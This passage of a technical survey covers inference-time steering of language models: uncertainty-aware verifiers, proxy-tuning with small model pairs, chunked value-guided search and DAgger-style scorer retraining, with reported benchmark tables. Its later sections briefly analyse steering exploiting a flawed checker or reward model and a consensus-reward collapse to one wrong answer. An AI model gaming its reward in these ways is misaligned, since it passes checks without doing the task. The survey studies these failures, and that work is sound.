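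These differences also explain much of random acceptance's lead. Beam search with both scorers and a final vote averaged 60.8%, so random acceptance itself added about two points. As steering grew stronger, the average rose from 59.5% at α = 1 to 61.9% at 5 and 63.1% at 10, then fell slightly to 62.5% at 20. But the method draws at most five proposals per step, so even a very large α could only pick the best of five. Unlike VGB, the method also never revises a step it has accepted, so its errors can still accumulate.

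### Scorers that report their own reliability

A search could also discount scores that are likely to be wrong. To train a step verifier, researchers often have the base model write several completions of each partial solution, say 16, and the verifier learns to predict the share that succeed. That share is a rough estimate of the true probability of success. If the true probability is 0.5, usually 6 to 10 of the 16 completions succeed, but the number can easily fall outside that range.

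Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, trained a verifier to predict a range of plausible probabilities instead of a single number. Its output has a mean μ, which serves as the usual score, and a concentration κ, which is high when the verifier is confident. Training maximises the probability of the observed number of successes and penalises high confidence when the mean is far from the observed share. The standard deviation of the prediction is

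√(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)).

For a score of 0.8, this is 0.2 at κ = 3 and 0.04 at κ = 99.

A search can then subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the score. Suppose one step scores 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.2 and another scores 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.04. Ranking by score alone picks the first. Subtracting one standard deviation gives 0.65 and 0.76, so the search picks the second. This counteracts the advantage of overrated candidates, provided their scores have larger standard deviations.

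Li and colleagues tested the verifier on four benchmarks of mathematics and science problems, many with images. It chose the best of 16 finished solutions, penalizing those with many uncertain steps. Across four versions built on different models, it averaged 1.3 to 3.4 points higher accuracy than a standard verifier choosing from the same solutions. A second procedure stops early if one solution is reliably ahead, and otherwise restarts a competing solution from just before a doubtful step. This procedure was more accurate than always writing 16 solutions and used up to 34% less text.

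Neither test steered every step of a solution. The verifier learns its confidence from the same partial solutions as its scores, so it may assign high confidence to wrong scores for prefixes unlike any of them. In the invented example with deceptive steps, discounting would help only if the verifier gave those steps a low κ, but steps that mislead the scorer may well get a high one.

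## Does a small model mislead a larger one over long outputs?

Tuning a model with 70 billion parameters is expensive. It costs much less to tune a small model, compare it with its untuned version, and apply the difference to the large model while it writes. The pair of small models then acts as the scorer, and there is no need to train a separate reward model or verifier. At each step, the probability of token t is proportional to

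L(t | prefix) × (S⁺(t | prefix) / S⁻(t | prefix))^α,

where L is the large model, S⁺ and S⁻ are the tuned and untuned small models, and α is the strength of the steering, usually 1. If tuning made the small model twice as likely to write a token, steering doubles that token's weight in the large model. All three models read the same prefix. Over a long output, that prefix may look less and less like anything the small models would have written themselves.

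### Results on short answers

*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used this rule to stop GPT-2 Large from writing toxic text. It replaced the untuned model with one trained on about 160,000 toxic comments, and paired that with one trained on harmless comments. Unsteered GPT-2 wrote something toxic at least once in 25 attempts for 52% of prompts. A pair of the smallest GPT-2 models cut this to 11.8%, and a pair as large as the base model cut it to 12.8%. The smaller pair hurt fluency more, raising perplexity from 25.5 to 38.2, while the larger pair raised it to 32.4. The continuations were at most 20 tokens long, too short to show much accumulated error.

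Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, explain why a pair of weak models can help a stronger one. When asked where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born, their small untuned model gives high probability to his year of birth and to two possible cities. The small tuned model favours the cities but doesn't identify the right one. The ratio of the tuned model's probabilities to the untuned model's therefore lowers the probability of the year, and the large model's own probabilities favour the correct city. Across three model families, this combination achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy from a small tuned model to a large tuned one, as judged by GPT-4.

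*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of this steering called *proxy-tuning*, and uses pairs of 7-billion-parameter models to steer Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. The table shows results for the 70-billion model. The last column gives the share of the gap between the untuned and the directly tuned large model that steering closed.

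| Task | Small tuned model alone | Large, untuned | Large, steered | Large, tuned directly | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| Truthful, informative answers | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% |
| Arithmetic, pair tuned for chat | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
| Arithmetic, pair tuned for arithmetic | 40.6 | 9.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 76% |
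| Writing Python functions | 68.9 | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 32% |
| Python questions from a web forum | 53.6 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 67.6 | 28% |

The paper's headline figure of 88% is an average over five tests of chat tuning, including one result above 100%. Steering recovered most of the gain on tasks where tuning mainly changes the style of the answer, but much less on arithmetic and code. On the forum questions, the steered large model did worse than the small tuned model alone.

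Later work extended the rule to other models. Proxy-tuning normally requires all the models to divide text into the same tokens, but *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) avoids this by combining predictions byte by byte. Llama 3.1 8B, steered this way by a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models, consistently beat both the unsteered Llama model and the small tuned model. *ProxyThinker* (2025) applies the rule to models that reason about images.

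### A consistent scorer, but for the small model

The pair's value for a prefix is the product of the ratios so far, which equals S⁺(prefix) / S⁻(prefix). As noted earlier, such a ratio is generally consistent only for the model in its denominator, which here is the untuned small model, not the large one.

Suppose the untuned small model gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and the tuned one gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The ratios of tuned to untuned probability are 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and their average, weighted by the untuned model's probabilities, is 1. Now consider two prefixes at which the small models make these predictions but the large model's predictions differ from one prefix to the other.

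| | Prefix X | Prefix Y |
|---|---|---|
| Large model's probability for A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Sum of probability × ratio (the normaliser) | 0.9 × 1.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 1.48 | 0.1 × 1.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.52 |
| Probability of A after steering | 0.97 | 0.31 |

Stepwise steering divides the probabilities by 1.48 at X and by 0.52 at Y so that they sum to one, and then discards both numbers. This loses information about which prefix is better. The large model tends to continue X with the token that the pair favours and Y with the one it disfavours, so X is the better prefix.

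Suppose X and Y are single tokens that the large model writes equally often, each with a ratio of 1. If the target reweights each complete two-token text by its total ratio, X should begin 74% of the texts and Y 26%. Stepwise steering instead begins half the texts with each token, which puts it at a total variation distance of 0.24 from the target. For a text made of ten such pairs, the distance is 0.58. The error accumulates even though the small models make no mistakes and no prefix is unfamiliar to them.

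Mitchell and colleagues define their target with a single sum over whole texts. Because that sum is intractable, they use a sum at each step instead, which they describe as an approximation. The proof by Rohatgi and colleagues that consistent scorers do not amplify errors therefore doesn't cover this use of the pair.

Correcting the choice between X and Y requires multiplying each by the normaliser that follows it. In a longer text, the correction is a sum over all possible continuations, which *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) defines as a context-specific global normalisation constant. *The Model Knows, the Decoder Finds* (2026) estimates such a sum from short trial continuations, and also trains a small add-on to predict it from the model's hidden states. Both versions improved the balance between accuracy and running time on reasoning benchmarks. However, that method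 steers by a power of one model's own probabilities, not by a ratio of two small models.

Whether the discarded normaliser counts as an error depends on the aim. Suppose direct tuning would change the large model's odds between A and B exactly as it changed the small model's. The tuned large model would then write A with probability 0.97 after X and 0.31 after Y, just as the steered one does. If the odds transferred like this at every prefix, stepwise steering would reproduce the directly tuned model at any length. Most experiments compare the steered model with the directly tuned one, so they test whether the effect of tuning transfers between sizes, not whether steering reaches the whole-text target.

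A strength α other than 1 also moves the average ratio away from 1. With α = 2, the ratios in the example become 2.56 and 0.16, and their average is 1.36 even under the untuned small model. *DExperts* used a strength of 2 to reduce toxicity and 3.2 to control sentiment.

### Scoring single tokens or longer chunks

A search can avoid normalising at every token by letting the large model write several tokens before the small models score them. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this with a form of beam search that keeps the partial responses with the highest log S⁺ − log S⁻, computed over the whole response so far.

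In the example above, a candidate's total ratio reflects both of its tokens. If the large model wrote many two-token candidates and the procedure drew one in proportion to its ratio, X would begin 74% of the results, matching the target. Zhou and colleagues keep the candidates with the highest values instead of drawing at random, so their method doesn't sample from the target. It does compare candidates without dividing by the normaliser, but it still doesn't account for text beyond the current chunk.

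Zhou and colleagues argue that the total ratio predicts the final reward well, since in theory it equals the value of the prefix when an ideally tuned model finishes the text. But in their search the large model finishes it, and they concede that the search may not achieve that value.

Their experiments used tuned and untuned versions of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to steer models of up to 8 billion parameters. Token-by-token steering, at the best of five strengths, did better than searching by chunks for positive film reviews, but chunk search did much better for summaries of forum posts. Short chunks worked best for the reviews and medium-length ones for the summaries. The researchers suggest that changing "hate" to "love" is often enough to change a review's sentiment, while a good summary depends on longer stretches of text.

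Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, compared both approaches using the same pair of 7-billion-parameter models. The large models were already instruction-tuned. The table gives their win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on 805 prompts, corrected for response length. Chunks were 30 tokens long. The last column uses a separate scorer trained by regression to predict the final reward from a prefix.

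| Steered model | Unsteered | Pair, every token | Pair, chunks | Regression scorer, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.0% | 10.1% | 12.0% | 13.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 16.9% | 16.1% | 18.6% | 19.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 19.5% | 19.6% | 22.8% | 27.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.6% | 25.3% | 28.6% | 32.5% |

Steering every token with the pair made almost no difference, while steering in chunks added 1.6 to 3.3 points. Chunks also did better than single tokens for all four models with a second pair. Part of the advantage comes from extra computation, because the chunk search generates four candidates at every stage. The token-by-token result is consistent with the proxy-tuning results, because those experiments began with untuned models that could hardly follow instructions and had much more to gain.

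When the regression scorer steered every token, a separate reward model's average score for Mistral's responses fell from 2.05 to −8.01, and for Mixtral's from 1.89 to −3.58. The two Llama models showed little change, so the effect depended on the combination of scorer and base model. The same scorer gave Mistral its best win rate when it ranked chunks, possibly because the large model writes every chunk, so an overrated token enters the text only if the large model generates it.

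Liu and colleagues combined the two approaches in *integrated value guidance*, in which the pair adjusts each token and the regression scorer ranks the chunks. This raised Llama 2 70B to 20.7% and Mixtral to 33.8%, but with Mistral it did slightly worse than ranking chunks with the regression scorer alone.

### Long reasoning

Two studies from 2025 steered Qwen2.5-32B through mathematical reasoning that could run to thousands of tokens. *RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used small models trained with reinforcement learning to reason, compared pairs of three sizes, and allowed up to 16,384 tokens per solution.

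| Benchmark | Unsteered | 1.5B pair | 7B pair | 14B pair | Tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 68.6 | 73.7 | 79.0 | 80.7 | 81.3 |
| AMC competition problems | 52.5 | 54.7 | 58.4 | 65.2 | 69.6 |
| AIME 2024 competition problems | 3.3 | 12.5 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 27.6 |
| Average gap closed, six benchmarks | | 27% | 63% | 85% | |

The 27% figure follows from the paper's accuracy scores. It may understate what a pair of models this size can do, because the steering prompt differed from the one used to train the 1.5B model.

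Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, used a small model to steer a large one towards a style of reasoning in which the model questions and corrects itself at length. The small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had been tuned on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. With up to 8,192 tokens per answer, the small model averaged 33.1% on six benchmarks of mathematics, science and code, the large model alone 35.0%, and the steered large model 42.5%. The steered model thus outperformed both, but steering closed only 30% of the gap between the large model and a 32-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 directly. It closed 45% of the gap to a model tuned on just 1,000 examples.

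The size of the pair is a simpler explanation for why so much of the gap remained, though drift over long outputs could also explain it. A 1.5B pair closed about the same share of the gap in both studies, 27% and 30%. When Zhang and colleagues switched to a tuned model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 22.5% to 35.8%. That closed 68% of the gap between the unsteered and directly tuned models, up from 25%. The maximum output length was the same in both cases. Neither paper's main results separate short solutions from long ones. The pair in the first study closed less of the gap on AIME than on MATH500, but AIME problems are also much harder, so this doesn't isolate the effect of length.

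Ouyang and colleagues also measured how closely steering reproduces the directly tuned model. They took 50 solutions written by that model and checked how often another model's most probable next token matched the next token in the solution. The unsteered large model matched 95.2% of the time, and the steered model 96.4%. If every mismatch ruined the solution, the steered model's chance of completing 500 tokens would be about one in 100 million. Yet the best steered model came within a point of the tuned model's accuracy on the same benchmark. Most mismatches must therefore be harmless or correctable, which is evidence against the assumption that a text never recovers from its first mismatch.

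### Prefixes that only the large model would write

A small model may be unable to follow an argument that a large one has written. If its tuned and untuned versions misjudge a token's probability by the same factor, the factor cancels in their ratio and doesn't change the large model's probabilities. The error affects the output when tuning has changed the small model's predictions on text it can't follow.

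Steering is particularly risky for tokens that both small models give very low probabilities. If one gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the other 0.0001, the difference is trivial for most purposes, but the ratio is 10. The large model may be right to give that token a high probability, but the steering then depends on the ratio of two poorly estimated numbers. *DExperts* limits the damage in the opposite case, where the base model gives a token a low probability. It removes such tokens before steering, so a large ratio can't bring them back.

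Ouyang and colleagues come closest to testing the small models on unfamiliar prefixes. They gave tuned and untuned pairs of different sizes the same 50 solutions, all written by the tuned 32-billion-parameter model. At each token, they compared the direction in which tuning had shifted each pair's scores. Steering closed more of the gap when the shifts agreed more closely. This supports the idea that agreement between sizes matters, but the evidence comes from a handful of model combinations. They also averaged the agreement over each solution, which would hide a decline towards the end, and they took the prefixes from the tuned large model rather than the steered one.

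The results of training the small model further are indirect evidence of a mismatch. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones, using solutions that the small and large models had written separately. The steered model's accuracy on the AMC problems rose from 62.2% to 63.7%. The same amount of training on the small model's solutions alone lowered it to 58.8%, so the large model's text evidently contained something that the small model's lacked. The training used only mathematics, and accuracy on code fell from 54.1% to 52.4%.

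The same researchers describe long solutions that went wrong under steering. In one, the model repeatedly derived the same condition for more than 1,000 tokens and then guessed. In another, it correctly worked out that a game position was winning, listed it as losing a few lines later, and so missed the pattern that would have solved the problem. In a third, it kept rereading the question instead of giving up a false assumption. These errors did build on earlier text, but a few chosen examples don't show how common they are, and reasoning models can also get stuck in loops without steering. Zhang and colleagues suggest lowering α when the text begins to repeat itself, so that the large model can break out of the loop.

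## Does training the scorer on steered text stop the drift?

If drift arises because steering reaches prefixes missing from the scorer's training data, one remedy from imitation learning is to label those prefixes and retrain the scorer on them. DAgger, which uses this approach, gets its labels from an expert. No expert can say exactly how promising half a proof is, but a prefix's true value is defined as the average outcome score of the base model's completions. The base model can complete any prefix, including a steered one, so averaging the scores of sampled completions can replace the expert's label.

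### How the loop works

Step verifiers already learn to predict the share of the base model's completions that succeed, as *FunPRM* (2026) describes. The remedy applies the same labelling to steered prefixes:

1. The current scorer steers the base model, which writes a set of texts.
2. The procedure cuts each text at a random position and keeps the prefix.
3. The base model, without steering, completes each prefix once or several times.
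4. The average outcome score of the completions becomes the prefix's label.
5. The new examples join all the earlier ones, the scorer trains on the whole collection, and the loop starts again.

Training on steered text gives the scorer many more relevant prefixes, but they are still hard to label. In the three-letter model with 32-letter texts, 10,000 base-model samples contained about three prefixes of twenty letters without a *c*. If steering avoids every *c*, 10,000 steered texts contain 10,000 such prefixes. Each still has twelve letters to go, and the chance that a completion also avoids *c*, which is the prefix's true value, is only 0.008. If 16 completions are sampled to label a prefix, all of them fail 88% of the time.

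DAgger needs an expert that can label any state on request, and the base model can do this. Its labels are noisy but correct on average, however strange the prefix, and they stay valid from round to round because the true value doesn't depend on the scorer. DAgger also needs some available scorer to fit all the collected prefixes at once, which is harder to guarantee. The third part of the argument is the expert's ability to recover from a wrong action, and training on steered text doesn't improve it. Once a token has ruled out success, the expert can't recover, and better labels only make the scorer less likely to choose such a token.

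A driver needs to know only the right action, but a scorer must also rate the tokens it should reject, and steered texts contain few of those. Step 3 adds some because the base model chooses the first token after the cut without the scorer.

### The price of a label

For a prefix with true value p and a 0/1 outcome score, the standard error of a label from K completions, as a fraction of the true value, is

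√((1 − p)/(pK)).

| True value | Chance that all 16 completions fail | Standard error with 16 completions, relative to the value | Completions needed for a relative error of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.002% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 19% | 0.75 | 900 |
| 0.02 | 72% | 1.75 | 4,900 |

When the true value is 0.02, the label is zero 72% of the time and otherwise at least 1/16, more than three times the true value. Steering requires comparing candidates, which is even harder. If one token leads to a value of 0.02 and another to 0.04, their labels rank the better token higher only 38% of the time, tie 46% of the time, and rank it lower 16% of the time.

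A network can average out much of this noise if it treats similar prefixes alike. Generating one completion for each of 4,900 similar prefixes then gives about the same precision as generating all 4,900 from one prefix, and covers more cases. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* (2025) looks for ways to reduce the noise with less computation. Completions still take many tokens to generate. If a 1,000-token text is cut in the middle, labeling that one prefix with 16 completions takes 8,000 tokens, while a single 1,000-token text from the base model gives a very noisy label to each of its 1,000 prefixes.

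Values this low occur in practice. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs with machine-checkable proofs of correctness. Before training, the average reward was 0.022. The model still improved quickly with eight completions per prompt, partly because the reward gave some credit to programs that could be built but not verified. Partial credit produces fewer zero labels, but it also teaches the scorer to favour programs that build but can't be verified.

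Not every low-quality prefix has a value near zero. In *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026), a model continued low-quality prefixes from weaker models and could reach correct solutions within a limited number of attempts. Labeling should also take less compute as steering improves, because good steering leads to prefixes with higher values. At a value of 0.3, all 16 completions from a prefix fail only 0.3% of the time.

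### A test with base-model completions

In *Q♯*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) built almost exactly this loop, citing DAgger as its basis. The current scorer steers a text up to a random position, the base model finishes it once, and the outcome becomes the label for the prefixes after the cut. The training set keeps the examples from all rounds. In most experiments, a one-billion-parameter scorer steered an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

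Their guarantee assumes that the class of scorers contains the exact one. It bounds the total shortfall over all rounds in reward minus a penalty for leaving the base model. For 0/1 outcomes, the leading term grows with the square root of a sum of (1 − p)/p over steps and rounds, where p is the probability that a completion has outcome 1. This ratio is the expected squared relative error of a label from one completion, and it is 49 when p is 0.02. If the ratio stays constant as text length H increases, the shortfall per round grows with √H and shrinks with more rounds. The loop can therefore, in theory, avoid the quadratic growth of behaviour cloning. But the bound also includes vocabulary size as a factor, which makes it far too loose to predict anything about a real model.

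The experiments say more. The table shows how much each design choice added to accuracy on held-out mathematics problems, in percentage points.

| Change | School problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| Training on all prefixes after the cut instead of only the first | +1.8 | +2.9 |
| Cross-entropy loss instead of squared error | +0.9 | +2.0 |
| A second round of the loop | +1.2 | +1.1 |

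The second round is the first in which a trained scorer steers the data collection, so it is the closest test of the remedy. It raised accuracy by only 1.2 points, or about nine of the roughly 750 held-out GSM8K problems, and further rounds brought no major improvement. The second round also added training data, which might have helped even without steering. Either drift did little harm in these solutions or two rounds did not remove it, and the accuracy figures don't show which.

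The full method also beat controlled decoding, whose scorer learns only from base-model text. With Llama 3 8B, the full method scored 78.4% on GSM8K, against 77.8% for controlled decoding, and 27.1% on MATH, against 24.9%, with less than half the KL divergence from the base model. But the two methods also differ in what their scorers learn and how they use it to steer. The scorer of Zhou and colleagues learns the distribution of the base model's rewards, which for 0/1 outcomes is given by the probability of success. Their method uses that distribution to compute the average of the exponential of the reward, as the target requires, and steers by the result. Controlled decoding learns only the average reward and steers by the exponential of that average.

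Steered prefixes made no visible difference on one task, in which the model had to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint. After ordinary training, the model picked the first branch at random. Both methods raised accuracy to nearly 100%. With five branches, the base model picks the right one in a fifth of its samples, so its own texts already contain plenty of successful examples.

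### Iterative value function optimisation

*Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also argues that a scorer trained only on base-model text is inaccurate on other text. Its method, called iterative value function optimisation in an earlier version of the paper, first samples four responses to each prompt from the base model. A reward model scores each response, and every prefix of that response gets the same score as its label. The method trains a scorer on these labels, uses it to steer sampling in the next round, and then trains a scorer on the rewards of the steered responses.

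The base model therefore no longer finishes the prefixes, which changes what the labels mean:

| Training method | Who writes the prefix | Who finishes the text | What the average label estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | Base model | Base model | True value |
| Zhou and colleagues | Steered model | Base model | True value |
| Liu and colleagues, from round two | Steered model | Steered model | Reward under steering |

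Suppose two equally probable tokens lead to success in 20% and 40% of the base model's completions. The target distribution gives the second token a probability of two thirds. Under perfect steering, both tokens always lead to success, so both get a label of 1, and a scorer trained on these labels would make them equally likely. Its scores would show only whether success is still possible. That works for a search for the highest reward, because steering really will finish the text. But the labels are wrong for sampling from the target distribution, and they change whenever the scorer does.

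The main comparison used a search that keeps the highest-scoring blocks of text. The table shows average rewards.

| Scorer | Summaries, up to 64 tokens | Dialogue, up to 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model applied directly to prefixes (Khanov and colleagues) | 3.55 | 2.1 |
| Ordinary regression on base-model text | 4.05 | about 2.7 |
| Liu and colleagues, one round | 4.25 | 2.8 |
| Liu and colleagues, two rounds | 4.3 | 3.1 |

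The second round raised the reward by 0.3 in dialogue but only 0.05 in summaries. A third round raised the dialogue reward slightly, to 3.15. The same reward model labelled the training data and measured the result, so part of the gain could come from exploiting its flaws. Comparisons judged by GPT-4 offer some reassurance, since the two-round responses beat unsteered ones 77.5% of the time, compared with 64.9% for ordinary regression.

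The most suggestive result is that, in summaries, the rewards from scorers trained on base-model text started to decline once the KL divergence per token passed 0.4. At 0.8 they were below 3.2, while the method of Liu and colleagues reached about 3.5. Drift would produce this pattern, since stronger steering leads further from base-model text. But the comparison was between complete methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the steered prefixes.

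Other results in the paper suggest that the training text need not closely match the steered text. A scorer trained on responses from a model with three billion parameters raised that model's reward by 11.8 and the reward of a model with eight billion by 12.8. In a test of resistance to harmful requests, a safety-trained Llama 3 gave safe answers 92.9% of the time. A scorer trained on its own responses raised this to 96.1%, and one trained on the responses of an uncensored Llama 3 raised it to 97.5%. The paper attributes the larger gain to the greater variety of the uncensored model's responses. With 200 test prompts, the difference between the two scorers is only about three answers, but training on the other model's responses at least did not make the answers less safe.

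### Separating steering from extra data

A fair test would train two scorers, one on steered prefixes and the other on base-model prefixes, using the same number of labels from base-model completions for each. It would then compare their errors at each position of long steered texts. Neither study did this.

In robotics, *ReGuide* (2026) steers a robot's controller during practice and then trains the controller on the resulting runs. With the number of runs held equal, steered practice beat unsteered practice by about 7 to 10 points on three manipulation tasks, and by 1.8 to 4.8 points on one of them with a second training procedure. The paper suggests that steered runs cover situations where the robot has gone off course but can still recover. This supports using steered data, but *ReGuide* used it to train the controller rather than the scorer.

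Large systems for steering language models have trained their scorers without steered prefixes. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) collected 2.5 million reasoning texts from DeepSeek models by generating several completions from random points in each initial text. *KARL* (2026) trains its value model on unsteered outputs from the model it will later steer, and reports that even a small value model raises rewards. Scorers trained on base-model text can therefore be useful on steered text, though neither result shows how much accuracy they lose there.

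### Correcting the generator instead

Most tests of the imitation remedy in text retrain the model that writes, not a scorer. In *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM*, Chang, Brantley and colleagues (2023) describe several of these methods by which model writes the beginning of a text (the roll-in) and which finishes it (the roll-out). In AggreVaTeD, the learner writes the beginning, a fixed guide model finishes the text, and a value network learns to predict the guide's reward. The remedy needs this same labelling, with the base model as the guide. The learner then changes its weights to favour tokens with high predicted value. On tasks that included summarising forum posts, the methods in this family did better than standard reinforcement learning. A value network trained this way can therefore teach a generator, but Chang and colleagues don't use it to choose tokens while the final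 model writes, so their experiments don't test whether its errors would build up.

In on-policy distillation, described earlier, a teacher model corrects a student's own text. Lin, Wohlwend and colleagues (2020), in *Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning*, first tested how well the teacher could finish translations that the student had begun. These translations scored 31.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, compared with 28.6 for the student alone and 33.8 for the teacher alone. The teacher could therefore make up for some of the student's errors, but not all of them. Students trained with this method scored 1.4 to 4.8 points higher on translation and summarisation than students trained without a teacher.

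*Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) describes the resulting conflict between training on prefixes that the student will actually reach and training on prefixes like the teacher's own, where the teacher is most reliable. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) found that DAgger-style training can do better than on-policy distillation on long tasks. Its models fixed 27.3% and 29.8% of a set of real software bugs, 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than with distillation. A scorer's labels avoid the teacher's reliability problem because the correct label for a prefix is, by definition, the base model's success rate from it, even if the prefix is strange and the base model handles it badly. But a completion supplies only a single success or failure, which is less information than the probabilities for the whole vocabulary that a teacher supplies in one pass.

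Where a reference answer exists, a dynamic oracle replaces the teacher. Given a partial output, it looks for the continuation that will score highest against the reference. If a translation has left out a word, copying the reference from the same position may repeat a word. The oracle instead continues from what the model has written. *Improving Autoregressive Training with Dynamic Oracles* (Yang, Visvanathan and colleagues, 2024) computed the oracle exactly for tagging names in text, where DAgger scored 0.5 to 1.9 points higher than ordinary training in the reported comparisons. For translation, the paper had to approximate the oracle by search, and DAgger scored between 11.2 and 11.4, below the starting model's 11.7. By that late stage of training, the oracle's continuations were hardly better than the reference.

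An earlier attempt, *Fixing exposure bias with imitation learning needs powerful oracles* (Hormann and Sokolov, 2021), failed more clearly. It took its oracle from an older kind of translation system. The oracle far surpassed the student when continuing reference translations, but lost more than 20 BLEU points when continuing imperfect ones. Training with the oracle's corrections slightly lowered the student's score, from 34.3 to 34.1 at best. An expert's skill on good text is therefore weak evidence of how well it corrects flawed text. The corresponding danger for a scorer is that the base model almost never succeeds from steered prefixes, so nearly every label is zero.

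Cundy and Ermon (2023), in *SequenceMatch*, added a backspace action that lets the generator undo a mistake by deleting the last token. They also inserted random wrong tokens followed by backspaces into the training text. Their loss compares the model's own outputs with human text, so the model also learns from prefixes it wrote itself.

| Training of Llama 2 7B | Similarity to human text (MAUVE, higher is better) | Perplexity (lower is better) |
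|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.85 | 6.99 |
| Standard, with backspace | 0.84 | 7.02 |
| SequenceMatch | 0.91 | 7.13 |

The backspace alone brought no benefit, so the gain depended on the new loss. In arithmetic, the researchers started four answers with wrong digits, and the model deleted those digits each time. It then reached the right answer in two cases, although the paper reports three. These results show that a model can learn to detect and remove errors in its own text, but they don't involve a scorer. The sampler of Rohatgi and colleagues uses only the scores to decide when to delete, and it needs no such training. Its scorer does need to rate faulty prefixes accurately, and inserting mistakes into the scorer's training text might help.

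### Problems that retraining leaves or makes worse

Labelling by completion assumes that the outcome score is right. Suppose a checker accepts all correct solutions and also one kind of wrong solution, which makes up 1% of the base model's output. If 20% of the output is correct, ideal steering produces the wrong kind 4.8% of the time. If only 0.1% is correct, ideal steering produces it 91% of the time. A crude scorer might never learn to recognise such a rare kind of text. Each round of retraining on steered text supplies more examples of it, all with the top score, so a better-trained scorer will favour it more reliably.

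*ScalePRM* (2025) reports a collapse of this type in a generator. Without known answers, the researchers rewarded a model for agreeing with the consensus of 16 solutions. Accuracy at first kept pace with training on true answers, but it collapsed after 150 steps because the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Steering doesn't change the base model's weights, so it can't alter the output as freely, but a loop that repeatedly fits a flawed outcome score still pushes the output toward this kind of collapse.

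Retraining the scorer also changes the steering, which then reaches new prefixes. If the labels come from base-model completions, the scorer is trained toward the same true values in every round, so these shifts should shrink as it improves. The small gains after the second round in both studies are consistent with that. Keeping the old examples helps the scorer retain what it learned in earlier rounds. In the three-letter model, a scorer trained only on its latest texts would see no prefix with a *c* and could lose the scores that steered generation away from such prefixes. A developer who later steers harder, or searches among more candidates, will also reach prefixes that the retraining loop never collected.

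Better labels do not remove selection error either. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse searches that keep the highest-scoring partial solutions and cannot return to those they discard. They conclude that refining the verifier lowers the risk at each step, but that choosing the maximum still favours hopeless candidates that the verifier overrates. If retraining cuts the chance of a fatal choice from 2% to 1% per step, the chance of completing 50 steps without one rises only from 36% to 61%.

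Their own method keeps the same verifier, without any retraining, and changes how partial solutions are selected. It chooses the set with the highest total score after subtracting a penalty for similarity. The penalty is a constant times the square root of the summed similarities over every ordered pair of members, including each member paired with itself. The square root is 2 for two identical solutions and about 1.41 for two unrelated ones. The verifier tends to make the same errors on similar solutions, so the penalty stops solutions based on one overrated idea from filling the whole set. This improved on ordinary verifier-guided search by 17% to 35% on average.
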